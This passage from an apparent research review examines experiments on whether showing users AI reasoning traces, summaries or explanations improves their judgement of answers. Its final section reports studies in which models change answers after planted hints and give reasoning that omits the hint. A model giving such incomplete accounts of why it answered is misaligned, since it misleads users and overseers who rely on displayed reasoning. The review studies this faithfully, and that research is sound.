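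In these counts, people who saw only R1's answer said they already knew the answers to 18% of their problems, compared with about 6% for people who saw the trace. They said so before seeing any of R1's output, so the display can't have caused the difference. This imbalance made the answer-only display look better than it was, because people who already know the answer don't need help from the display.

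Leaving those problems out gives a fairer comparison, and one closer to the experiment's purpose, which was to study people who can't verify the answer themselves. The reconstructed counts give these acceptance rates for the remaining problems:

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.9% | 57.7% | −5.8 points |
| Full trace | 74.2% | 53.1% | 21.1 points |
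| Trace summary | 63.2% | 53.9% | 9.3 points |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 72.3% | 59.1% | 13.2 points |

People who saw only the answer couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted slightly more of the wrong answers than of the right ones, probably by chance. People who saw the trace were better at telling them apart, by about 2.6 standard errors if the judgements are independent. This result is stronger than the one for all problems combined, but the comparison was unplanned, the experiment was small, and a few unusual participants could have produced much of the difference. I think this is a reason to doubt that traces only persuade people, but it doesn't prove that they help people judge answers.

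The trace may help because it sometimes shows readers that the model is having difficulty with a question. When participants said that a trace had not helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and most of the answers in these cases were wrong.

Most large companies now show summaries of the reasoning, which would lose much of this signal. Across all problems, the summary raised acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 3.2 points, but both changes are smaller than one standard error.

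### When readers can check the reasoning

In the hiring experiment, managers had information that the AI lacked, and the reasoning drew their attention away from it. In the exam experiment, by contrast, participants mostly knew less than the model, so almost anything in the trace could help them. Two other 2026 experiments suggest that it also matters whether readers can check what they are shown, although neither used reasoning traces.

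In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. People who saw its written explanations as well as its answers agreed with 89.2% of the right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the answers. When the model was wrong, people who saw explanations found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't. The overall accuracy of people who saw explanations was 72.5%, higher than the model's 60%.

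This is an unusually good result for written explanations. It fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasons. However, each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Going by the percentages, the improvement in recovery is about 2.7 standard errors if the judgements are independent.

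The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, where people had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. People shown a language model's explanation recovered from only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any display. However, the differences between displays were not quite significant, and the answers came from different models, which made different mistakes. In a separate study of 27 people, Cohen and colleagues showed participants the model's answer to each puzzle, then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after participants saw the answer. It barely changed after they saw the explanation, at 48.8%, but they became more confident.

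In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's intermediate results: what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time both when these two conclusions agreed and when they disagreed.

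People followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, even though the advice was no more likely to be right in those cases. Seeing that the assessments disagreed didn't change their decisions. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues report that explanations improved accuracy, but when advice is right three times in four, people can become more accurate just by following it more often.

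Reasoning traces often contain similar agreement. In the integral problem, R1 derived its rule twice and got the same result both times. The same model did both derivations, so a mistaken assumption in the first could carry over into the second, but a reader could easily take the matching results as independent confirmation.

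## Do people solve problems better when they see the trace?

People don't seem to solve problems better when they see a model's reasoning. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people scored about the same with a trace summary as with the answer alone, and lower with a full trace. But the people who saw full traces were using a different model, so the trace may not have caused the lower scores.

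### Ten problems and three displays

The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and methods in advance. In it, 559 people in the United States worked on ten multiple-choice logic problems in the style of the law-school admission test, with an AI chat window beside each problem. They had to send the assistant at least one message per problem and could send as many more as they liked. They then gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After the last problem, they estimated how many they had answered correctly.

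One group saw only GPT-5's answers. Another saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning, followed by its answer. The third saw gpt-oss-20b's full trace and then had to press a button to see its answer.

The researchers chose ten problems on which the two models did equally well, each getting five right. GPT-5 is normally much better. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 98% to 99% of logical-reasoning questions from real admission tests. Some of its mistakes in the experiment may have been defensible. In one sample problem, the task is to choose the statement that most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. The options include that jumbo shrimp may not be very big and that good people may not have good sense, and a reader could argue for either. If the official answer is debatable, someone can be marked wrong for following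 a sensible argument.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Trace summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

Fernandes and colleagues predicted that both the full trace and the summary would raise scores. The summary made no significant difference. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the 95% interval for its effect runs from a loss of 0.37 problems to a gain of 0.23, so any benefit is probably small. The full-trace group solved 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group, far more than chance would explain.

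Someone who copied every answer from the model would have scored 5. All three groups scored higher than that, so people must have corrected some of the model's mistakes. The paper's discussion describes the full-trace group as performing at the model's level, but its significance test shows that the group scored higher.

The lower scores could mean that people who saw full traces followed more wrong answers, or that they rejected more right ones. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the problems the models got right and wrong, so we can't tell which. Scores in the full-trace group were also less spread out, which is weak evidence that more people copied the model.

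### A different model and a button

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b had the same score on the ten problems, but other differences between them could have affected people's scores. Participants could question the assistant about its answer, and GPT-5 probably gave better replies than gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a computer with 16 GB of memory. One model's mistakes may also have been easier to spot than the other's.

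The text was not meant for users. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells developers not to show people the model's raw reasoning without filtering, moderating or summarising it first. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full traces, which might have been easier to follow.

The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it gave people a chance to think before seeing the model's answer, so if it had any effect, it should have raised scores. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Some people may have moved on without pressing the button and missed a correct answer. They don't report how often this happened.

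The researchers suggest a better test, in which everyone would use the same model and some people would see its full traces while others saw summaries. Whether people had the button could then be varied separately. Their experiment shows only that people did worse with a full trace, a smaller model and a button than with GPT-5's answers alone. The researchers mention the model when they report this result in the abstract, but in the conclusion they write only that full traces impaired performance. In Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, where every answer came from the same model, people who saw full traces judged the answers at least as well as people who didn't.

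### Trust, enjoyment and workload

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and enjoyment by 0.58 on a seven-point scale, without raising scores. (Enjoyment here means how interesting, exciting and novel people found the interaction.)

This comparison is also flawed because only the people who saw a trace or a summary answered extra questions after every problem. They rated how useful the reasoning was, whether it matched the answer, and how confident they were in the model's answer. Answering thirty of these questions may have drawn their attention to the reasoning and affected their trust ratings at the end. In both the trace and summary groups, average confidence in the model's answers was about 77 out of 100, although only half of the answers were right.

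Fernandes and colleagues had expected full traces to be the most work, and in an early workshop version they suggested that the extra text might leave people with less capacity for critical thinking. But overall workload ratings hardly differed between the groups. The overall rating is an average of six scales, and two of them moved in opposite directions:

| | Answer only | Full trace | Trace summary |
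|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 29.7 | 28.8 |
| Physical demand (0 to 100) | 27.0 | 33.6 | 39.4 |

The paper doesn't test these differences for statistical significance, but each trace group differs from the answer-only group by more than two standard errors on both scales. People were less frustrated when they could see some reasoning. The difference in physical demand is surprising for a reading task. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants linked physical demand to the actions they had to take to reach the model's output, which would suggest that the button caused the difference here. But the summary group had no button and reported the most physical demand, so the extra rating questions are a more likely cause.

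Raw traces can be tiring when reading them is the whole task. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had separate groups of 25 people read and rate different kinds of reasoning. The group that read DeepSeek R1's raw traces rated mental demand at 4.65 out of 5 and frustration at 4.58, compared with 2.87 and 2.04 for the group that read summaries. People solving logic problems could skim or ignore a long trace, which may be why the trace didn't add to their workload.

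### How well people knew their own scores

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. People overestimated their scores significantly more with full traces than with answers alone, because they solved 0.72 fewer problems but their average guess was only 0.01 lower. These figures suggest that people didn't notice they were doing worse, although the paper describes full traces as inflating people's confidence in their own performance.

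(The workshop version gives much larger overestimation, 3.16 with full traces and 2.37 with summaries. The spread of those figures was about three times as large as in the final paper, probably because they included a few impossible guesses of more than ten. The researchers later excluded participants who made such guesses.)

The confidence ratings measure two kinds of self-knowledge. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. *Calibration* is whether their average confidence matches the share of answers they get right. Someone who gets 60% right and is 90% sure of every answer has no sensitivity and is overconfident by 30 points. If they lowered their confidence to 60% on every answer, they would be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

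| | Answer only | Full trace | Trace summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra confidence in right answers | 6.5 points | 4.7 points | 6.2 points |
| AUC | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |
| Average confidence | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Problems solved | 61.8% | 54.6% | 61.1% |
| Overconfidence | 18.9 points | 26.5 points | 22.2 points |

The first two rows show sensitivity, where an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every group had a little sensitivity, and the groups did not differ significantly. Neither kind of trace helped people work out which of their answers were wrong.

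People who saw full traces were less well calibrated than those who saw only answers. Their overconfidence was 7.6 points higher, with 7.2 points coming from lower scores and only 0.4 from higher confidence. The group that saw summaries fell in between and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

The researchers also calculated a Brier score, which combines both kinds of self-knowledge. It is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The average scores were 0.289 with answers alone, 0.342 with full traces and 0.296 with summaries. Leaving the slider at 50 for every problem would have given 0.25, better than all three.

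People also overestimate their own performance when they see no trace, and when they use no AI at all. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 similar problems. People using ChatGPT solved 13.3 on average and thought they had solved 17.1, while people working without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems.

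In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which used a different task, 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and on average they guessed too low in every condition, with or without AI. People in the trace experiment may have guessed high because they expected the assistant to be good. Before the 2024 study's first experiment, participants expected ChatGPT alone to solve about 16.5 of the 20 problems, or 83%. Someone with similar expectations of GPT-5 would naturally guess that they had solved about eight out of ten with its help.

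### Did enjoyment cause the overestimation?

Fernandes and colleagues looked for an explanation with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable. They considered two, trust and enjoyment. The analysis first estimates how much the display changed enjoyment, then how strongly enjoyment predicts overestimation among people with the same display and the same level of trust. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect. For full traces, measured in standard deviations, this is

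$$0.45 \times 0.15 \approx 0.07.$$

The 95% interval is 0.02 to 0.13, and the result for summaries was almost identical. The path through trust was not significant. The researchers conclude that the effect on overestimation came through enjoyment rather than trust, and they link this to theories of processing fluency.

The effect is small, about a seventh of a problem out of ten, or a fifth of the extra overestimation with full traces. The researchers say that enjoyment fully explains the effect for summaries, but summaries had not significantly increased overestimation. Enjoyment is also hard to separate from trust, because people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly (the correlation was 0.65). When the researchers left enjoyment out, trust had a significant indirect effect.

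A mediation analysis also can't show by itself that enjoyment causes overestimation. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that assigning treatments at random lets researchers conclude that the treatment changed the intermediate variable, but not that the intermediate variable changed the outcome. Here the intermediate variable is enjoyment, which researchers didn't assign at random. People who like AI in general might both enjoy the chat more and expect to have done better with it.

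*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* lists the order of measurement as another common problem. People in this experiment guessed their scores before they rated their enjoyment, so believing they had done well may have made them remember the chat as more enjoyable.

The group averages also fit poorly with the idea that enjoyment made people think they had done better. If it had, both trace groups should have given higher guesses than the answer-only group. The trace groups enjoyed the chat much more, but their guesses were nearly the same as the answer-only group's. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to vary how enjoyable the chat is while keeping the reasoning the same.

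### What people said they did with the traces

The researchers asked participants how they had used the chatbot and sorted the replies from the two trace groups into types:

| | Full trace | Trace summary |
|---|---|---|
| Took answers mainly from the model | 35% | 28% |
| Used the reasoning as a guide | 31% | 39% |
| Compared it with their own answer | 21% | 29% |
| Found the trace a burden | 10% | no such category |

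One person who saw full traces said they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another said the model had guided them step by step and made them more confident of choosing the right answer. A third solved each problem while the model was still generating its trace, then checked its logic against their own. Some people found the trace a burden. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to "dumb it down" and shorten it, in effect requesting the summary display.

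Fernandes and colleagues suggest that full traces may encourage people to hand over more of the work to the model, perhaps because the traces look thorough. But the difference between 35% and 28% is about 1.7 standard errors, and the two groups used different models. The paper doesn't compare the scores of people who used the traces in different ways, so it is unclear whether those who compared the model's reasoning with their own did better.

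Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they work with AI. Those who reported doing more of this tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18), so people's descriptions of their own habits may not be a good guide to how accurately they judge their performance.

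## Which flaws in a rationale do readers notice?

Readers often notice when a rationale contradicts itself or mentions something that isn't there, but they tend to overlook a missing step. Noticing a flaw helps them reject wrong answers only if flaws are more common in rationales for wrong answers than in those for right ones. That was probably true of ChatGPT's own mistakes in two of the earlier experiments. In other experiments, researchers planted flaws in rationales for right answers too, and people became less willing to accept those answers.

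### Contradictions in ChatGPT's mistakes

In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT judged only 35% of claims correctly. From participants' comments, the researchers found that 40.7% of these correct judgements relied on an inconsistency in the explanation. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and went to New York "to be submerged in soil". ChatGPT called the claim false but explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. A participant wrote that the explanation sounded "like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

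The percentage represents only about ten correct rejections, because the group made about 70 judgements on wrong explanations and got about 25 right. That is one rejection based on a contradiction for every seven of those judgements. It is unclear how good people were at spotting contradictions without a count of the ones they missed. Another group saw Wikipedia passages as well as the explanation, and only 15.9% of its correct rejections relied on a contradiction, while 63.5% relied on the passages.

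Flaws also misled a few participants into rejecting correct verdicts. About a quarter of these rejections involved wrong or poor reasoning in ChatGPT's explanation. That is about eight of the roughly 250 judgements on explanations with correct verdicts, a much lower rate than ten in 70.

Kim and colleagues had planned to check the explanations in their trivia experiment for contradictions. They found them in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers and none of the twelve for right ones. In one, the invented AI system Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, it answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, it answered that the platypus is the only mammal that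 doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas as another.

The table compares people's responses to wrong answers, including those that came with source links:

| | No explanation | Consistent explanation | Contradictory explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 616 | 461 | 155 |
| Agreed with Theta | 73.2% | 83.3% | 69.7% |
| Answered correctly | 26.8% | 16.7% | 30.3% |
| Rated quality of justification (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 5.59 | 5.13 |

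People agreed with contradictory explanations significantly less often than with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues write in their introduction that people also relied on contradictory explanations less than on wrong answers with no explanation, but that difference is only 3.5 points, less than one standard error, and they report no test of it in the text. Contradictions seem to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect without making people more sceptical of the answer itself.

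Seven in ten people still agreed with an answer whose explanation contradicted it, and they rated the justification far higher than they rated a bare answer. Confidence averaged about 5.5 out of 7 across consistent and contradictory explanations, and 5.2 without an explanation. It was highest with consistent explanations, but the researchers don't list it among the significant differences between the two kinds.

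The 155 responses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all concern the same three texts and the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random. People may have had different hunches about echidnas or skin than about the subjects of the other nine questions. A better test would give everyone the same wrong answer and vary only whether the explanation contradicted it.

Noticing a contradiction may be most useful when people can investigate it. In the team's preliminary study, a participant asked ChatGPT whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, asked three more rounds of questions to check individual facts, and reached the right answer. Participants in the main experiment could not ask follow-up questions.

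### How much a contradiction reveals

Suppose the proportions in the trivia experiment held everywhere, so that a quarter of explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves and no explanation for a right answer did. A contradiction would then prove the answer wrong, but finding none after a careful check would lower the estimated chance of a mistake only slightly. Of the experiment's 24 explanations, 21 had no contradiction, and nine of those 21 supported a wrong answer, so the chance would fall from 50% to 43%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it would fall from 10% to about 7.7%.

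The assumption about right answers matters a great deal. Even with no contradictions found in twelve explanations, the true rate could be as high as about 22%, and a much lower rate would make contradictions an unreliable sign of a wrong answer. If 3% of right answers came with a contradictory explanation, a model that was right 90% of the time would produce 2.7 such explanations for right answers per hundred questions, compared with 2.5 for wrong answers, so more than half of the contradictions would be false alarms.

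### Planted flaws in moral judgements

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which flaws people notice by adding them to rationales. They paid 800 people to look at one picture each, with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and a step-by-step rationale for the verdict written by GPT-4V. In some rationales, the researchers deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on, reversed a claim so that it conflicted with another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

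Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The situations came from a collection that labels each one as acceptable or unacceptable, and half of the verdicts matched the label. The labels record annotators' opinions, so a verdict that didn't match wasn't necessarily wrong.

| | Flagged an error, all verdicts | Flagged, matching verdict | Flagged, non-matching verdict | Agreement, matching verdict | Agreement, non-matching verdict |
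|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Readers flagged most of the contradictions and invented details, but fewer than half of the missing steps. Park and colleagues suggest that readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but have to work out what should be there to notice a missing step. Some readers may also have understood the argument and not counted the gap as an error because the missing step seemed too obvious to mention.

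These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone to say whether there was an error. The pictures also made errors easier to spot, since readers could see that a dog mentioned in the text was missing without looking anything up. Invented facts in plain text are harder to spot. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small group of specialists from one institution evaluated language model output, and fluent wording and citations could keep them from noticing factual errors.

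The columns for matching and non-matching verdicts show that some people flagged errors because they disliked the verdict. When the rationale was flawless, more than a quarter of people said it contained an error if the verdict was unpopular, compared with 4% if it was popular. But people distinguished flawed rationales from flawless ones about equally well in both cases. Contradictions raised the share who flagged an error by 51 percentage points when the verdict matched the label and by 55 points when it didn't.

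Flaws in a rationale lowered users' trust in Park and colleagues' study. Across all verdicts, a contradiction lowered average trust from 3.23 to 2.33, and an invented detail lowered it to 2.22. The abstract says users often equate trust with agreement, "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning", but "regardless" is too strong given these drops. Trust and agreement were still closely related, with a correlation of 0.82. After a flawless rationale, average trust was 4.45 when the verdict matched the label and 1.97 when it didn't.

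People who missed the error in a flawed rationale gave almost the same ratings as people who saw a flawless one. Those who missed it averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 for those who flagged it. This fits the idea that flaws don't affect people who don't notice them. However, people who disagreed with the verdict were more likely to flag an error in the first place, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from noticing the flaw.

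The researchers also counted how often people missed an error and reported high agreement or trust. For missing steps, the figure is 27.5% in the main text, but in the appendix it is 42% for matching verdicts and 35% for non-matching ones. No average of 42% and 35% can be 27.5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or calculated differently.

### Flawed reasons for right answers

Readers can go wrong by treating every flaw in a rationale as a warning about the verdict. Park and colleagues planted flaws equally often in rationales for popular and unpopular verdicts, so a flaw carried no information about the verdict. A contradiction lowered agreement ratings for popular verdicts by 1.24 points and for unpopular ones by only 0.09, partly because people already disagreed with the unpopular ones. The gap in agreement between the two shrank from 3.32 points to 2.17. Readers who marked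 down a verdict because of its rationale were reacting to a real error, but the error didn't help them judge the verdict.

The fact-checking experiment by Sun and colleagues probably had the same problem to a greater degree. The researchers wrote a correct and a flawed rationale for each claim, and they describe the correct one as aligned with the answer in their dataset. This suggests that every answer was right, as in the Miami example, although they don't say so directly. If so, the flawed rationales raised the share of answers that people wrongly rejected from 6% to 14%.

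The flawed rationale about Miami also contradicted itself by putting the city in California and then on the Atlantic. Most people know roughly where Miami is, which may be why so few rejected the answer. Several participants commented on such mismatches. One wrote that the final answer "seemed more right" while the reasoning pointed elsewhere, which made them more wary. Another said they wouldn't trust an answer if they found an error in one of the steps. That rule is sensible for ordinary model mistakes if flawed reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, but in this experiment it would have led them to reject correct answers.

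An experiment that planted flaws only in rationales for wrong answers would have the opposite bias, because any suspicion would improve people's accuracy. To find out whether noticing flaws helps readers, researchers need to use rationales written by models, with flaws as common as they are in practice for both right and wrong answers.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the wording of the rationales, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one. People flagged errors in 50.4% of hedged rationales, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The drop with confident wording was significant in their regression, but agreement and trust hardly changed.

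The paper says this shows that confident wording makes people less likely to notice flaws. However, the percentages seem to include rationales with no planted flaw. The three figures average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of rationale and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. Fewer false alarms probably don't explain the whole drop, because Park and colleagues found the largest effect on missing steps, which people already found hardest to notice.

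In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, acceptance did depend on whether the model added a sentence expressing certainty or doubt about its own reasoning. Such a sentence is more direct than words like "obvious" scattered through a rationale. The tasks also differed, and people who already have a view on whether something is morally acceptable may not care much how certain a model sounds.

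In both experiments, the researchers assigned the wording without tying it to how likely the model was to be right, so it could only mislead people. If a model hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong, people would be right to accept fewer of its hedged answers.

### Several answers that disagree

A model can also contradict itself across separate responses to the same question. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people gave in a pilot study. Participants gave an answer, read one, two or three passages from GPT-3.5, and answered again. Some passages named the United Kingdom and others Germany, and the researchers had edited the supporting details to be as similar as possible.

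The table shows how many people switched to the answer that most of their passages gave, among those who had started with a different one:

| | Most passages right | Most passages wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All passages agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| One of three disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A single dissenting passage made people much less willing to switch, but the effect was about the same whether the majority was right or wrong, so it reduced both overreliance and acceptance of right answers. Participants who noticed the disagreement said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or that matched what they already believed. One followed the majority and was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

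According to the abstract, inconsistency also improved people's comprehension. Average comprehension scores were similar with consistent and inconsistent passages, and the improvement appears only in a regression that adjusts for other factors, including the share of right passages. But passages disagree exactly when that share is neither 0% nor 100%, so the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of inconsistency from the effect of having at least one right passage to read. The comprehension measure also included a question about which country had the most laureates, so people could lose marks for believing a wrong passage even if they had understood it.

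The experiment used one question, and Lee and colleagues chose how many passages were wrong. In real use, disagreement between responses can be informative, because a model is more likely to change its answer when it is guessing. The results show how people react to disagreement, but they don't show whether asking a chatbot the same question three times would make people more accurate.

### Marking contradictions for readers

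People miss some contradictions. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting inconsistencies automatically and highlighting them, but they didn't test this. There seems to be no published experiment in which such highlighting changed what users accepted.

Models can probably do the detection. Park and colleagues asked a model the same question as their participants, whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and it did about as well as they did. When the researchers also gave it definitions of the three flaws, it improved considerably:

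| | People | Model, same question | Model, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged contradictions | 69% | 75% | 98% |
| Flagged invented details | 66% | 82% | 99% |
| Flagged missing steps | 39% | 31% | 79% |
| Flagged flawless rationales | 16% | 20% | 20% |

The false alarms in the last row would be a serious problem for a tool. Suppose a chatbot was right 90% of the time and contradicted itself in a quarter of its wrong answers, but its rationales had no other flaws. At the rates in the last column, the tool would mark about 22 of every hundred answers, and only about four of those would be wrong. Many users would soon learn to ignore it. A tool that looked only for contradictions might raise fewer false alarms, since disputes about missing steps probably caused some of those in the last row. When the researchers told the model to look specifically for missing steps, it found 90%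 of them but also flagged half of the flawless rationales.

### As models become more coherent

Contradictions may become a less useful warning as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families each question 16 times. They called a mistake self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A user who checked an answer by asking again would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

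Software that relies on disagreement between answers has the same weakness. One method measures how much the meaning of a model's repeated answers varies. On science questions, its AUC for detecting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's mistakes was 0.88 when the mistakes varied and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when the model kept making the same mistake. Asking a different model may work better. A large Llama model consistently made the same mistake as a medium-sized Qwen model on only 9.6% of the questions where the Qwen model's mistakes were consistent.

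These results concern repeated short answers from older models, not contradictions within one explanation. The closest evidence on such contradictions comes from the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Training a model on approval made its arguments more consistent, and people accepted more of its wrong answers, although the training may have been unrealistic.

Park and colleagues also checked the unaltered rationales of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common flaw was missing steps, which they report in about 56% to 68% of rationales. This is hard to reconcile with another check in the same paper, which found flaws of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's rationales. Both checks used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Although the exact rate is unclear, missing steps were also the flaw that readers were least likely to notice.

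### Self-correction in reasoning traces

Contradictions are harder to use as a warning sign in reasoning traces, because a model that tries an approach and abandons it leaves contradictory statements behind. Readers need to distinguish mistakes the model corrected from those it kept. They also need to decide how to interpret phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check", which can appear even when the model finds nothing wrong.

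*ReTrace* (2025), which presents software for turning reasoning traces into diagrams, gives the example of a girl saving for a $100 wallet. She has half the money, and her relatives give her another $45. DeepSeek R1 worked out that she needed $5 more, then recalculated the sum, reread the question and solved it again with algebra. Someone reading quickly could take this checking for doubt, although the model got $5 every time.

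Reasoning models often check their answers repeatedly. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined traces from three 32-billion-parameter models. About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average. Adjusting the models' internal confidence could add or remove more than four of these proposals with little loss of accuracy. The amount of checking in a trace may therefore be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

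There is little evidence on how readers interpret a model's self-corrections. Some of Sun and colleagues' participants liked seeing them and regarded them as a form of quality control.

In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw full traces accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer or a summary. If self-correction in the traces led some readers to reject right answers, it did so too rarely to outweigh whatever made the traces convincing.

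## Does displayed reasoning show how the model decided?

Displayed reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. A reasoning trace can omit something that changed the answer, and a reader won't discover the omission by checking every step. In one 2026 test of twelve models, traces mentioned a planted cue in 40% to 90% of the cases where it had changed the answer, depending on the model. Traces are more informative when the model can't do the task without writing down its steps, though they can still omit things.

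Researchers themselves often treat displayed reasoning as an explanation. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought described them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Planting a cue

Researchers usually can't tell why a large model gave an answer, so they give it a known reason to choose one. They ask a question, ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The cue presumably caused the switch, so a faithful rationale should mention it.

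Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), one of their cues was a pattern in the position of the answers. For example, a prompt can begin with several solved questions whose right answer is always option A. The model then becomes more likely to choose A on the next question, and its reasoning gives other grounds for A without mentioning the pattern. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against the simple view that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

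Suppose a model correctly answers that Reno is west of Los Angeles. Someone then repeats the question with a note that a geography professor believes Reno is east, and the model switches to east and explains its answer by describing the Pacific coast. Each sentence about the coast may be true, but the note changed the answer, and the explanation doesn't mention the professor.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to models that generate a trace before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily a complete one.

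### Disclosure rates in 2026

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five kinds were written notes, and the sixth moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. The written notes led models to switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases.

Young then measured disclosure in two ways. In the main one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint. In the other, Young counted any trace with telltale wording, such as a mention of a professor's belief, as disclosing the hint, and had a panel of three models judge the rest.

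| Model | Disclosed, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, wording and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% |
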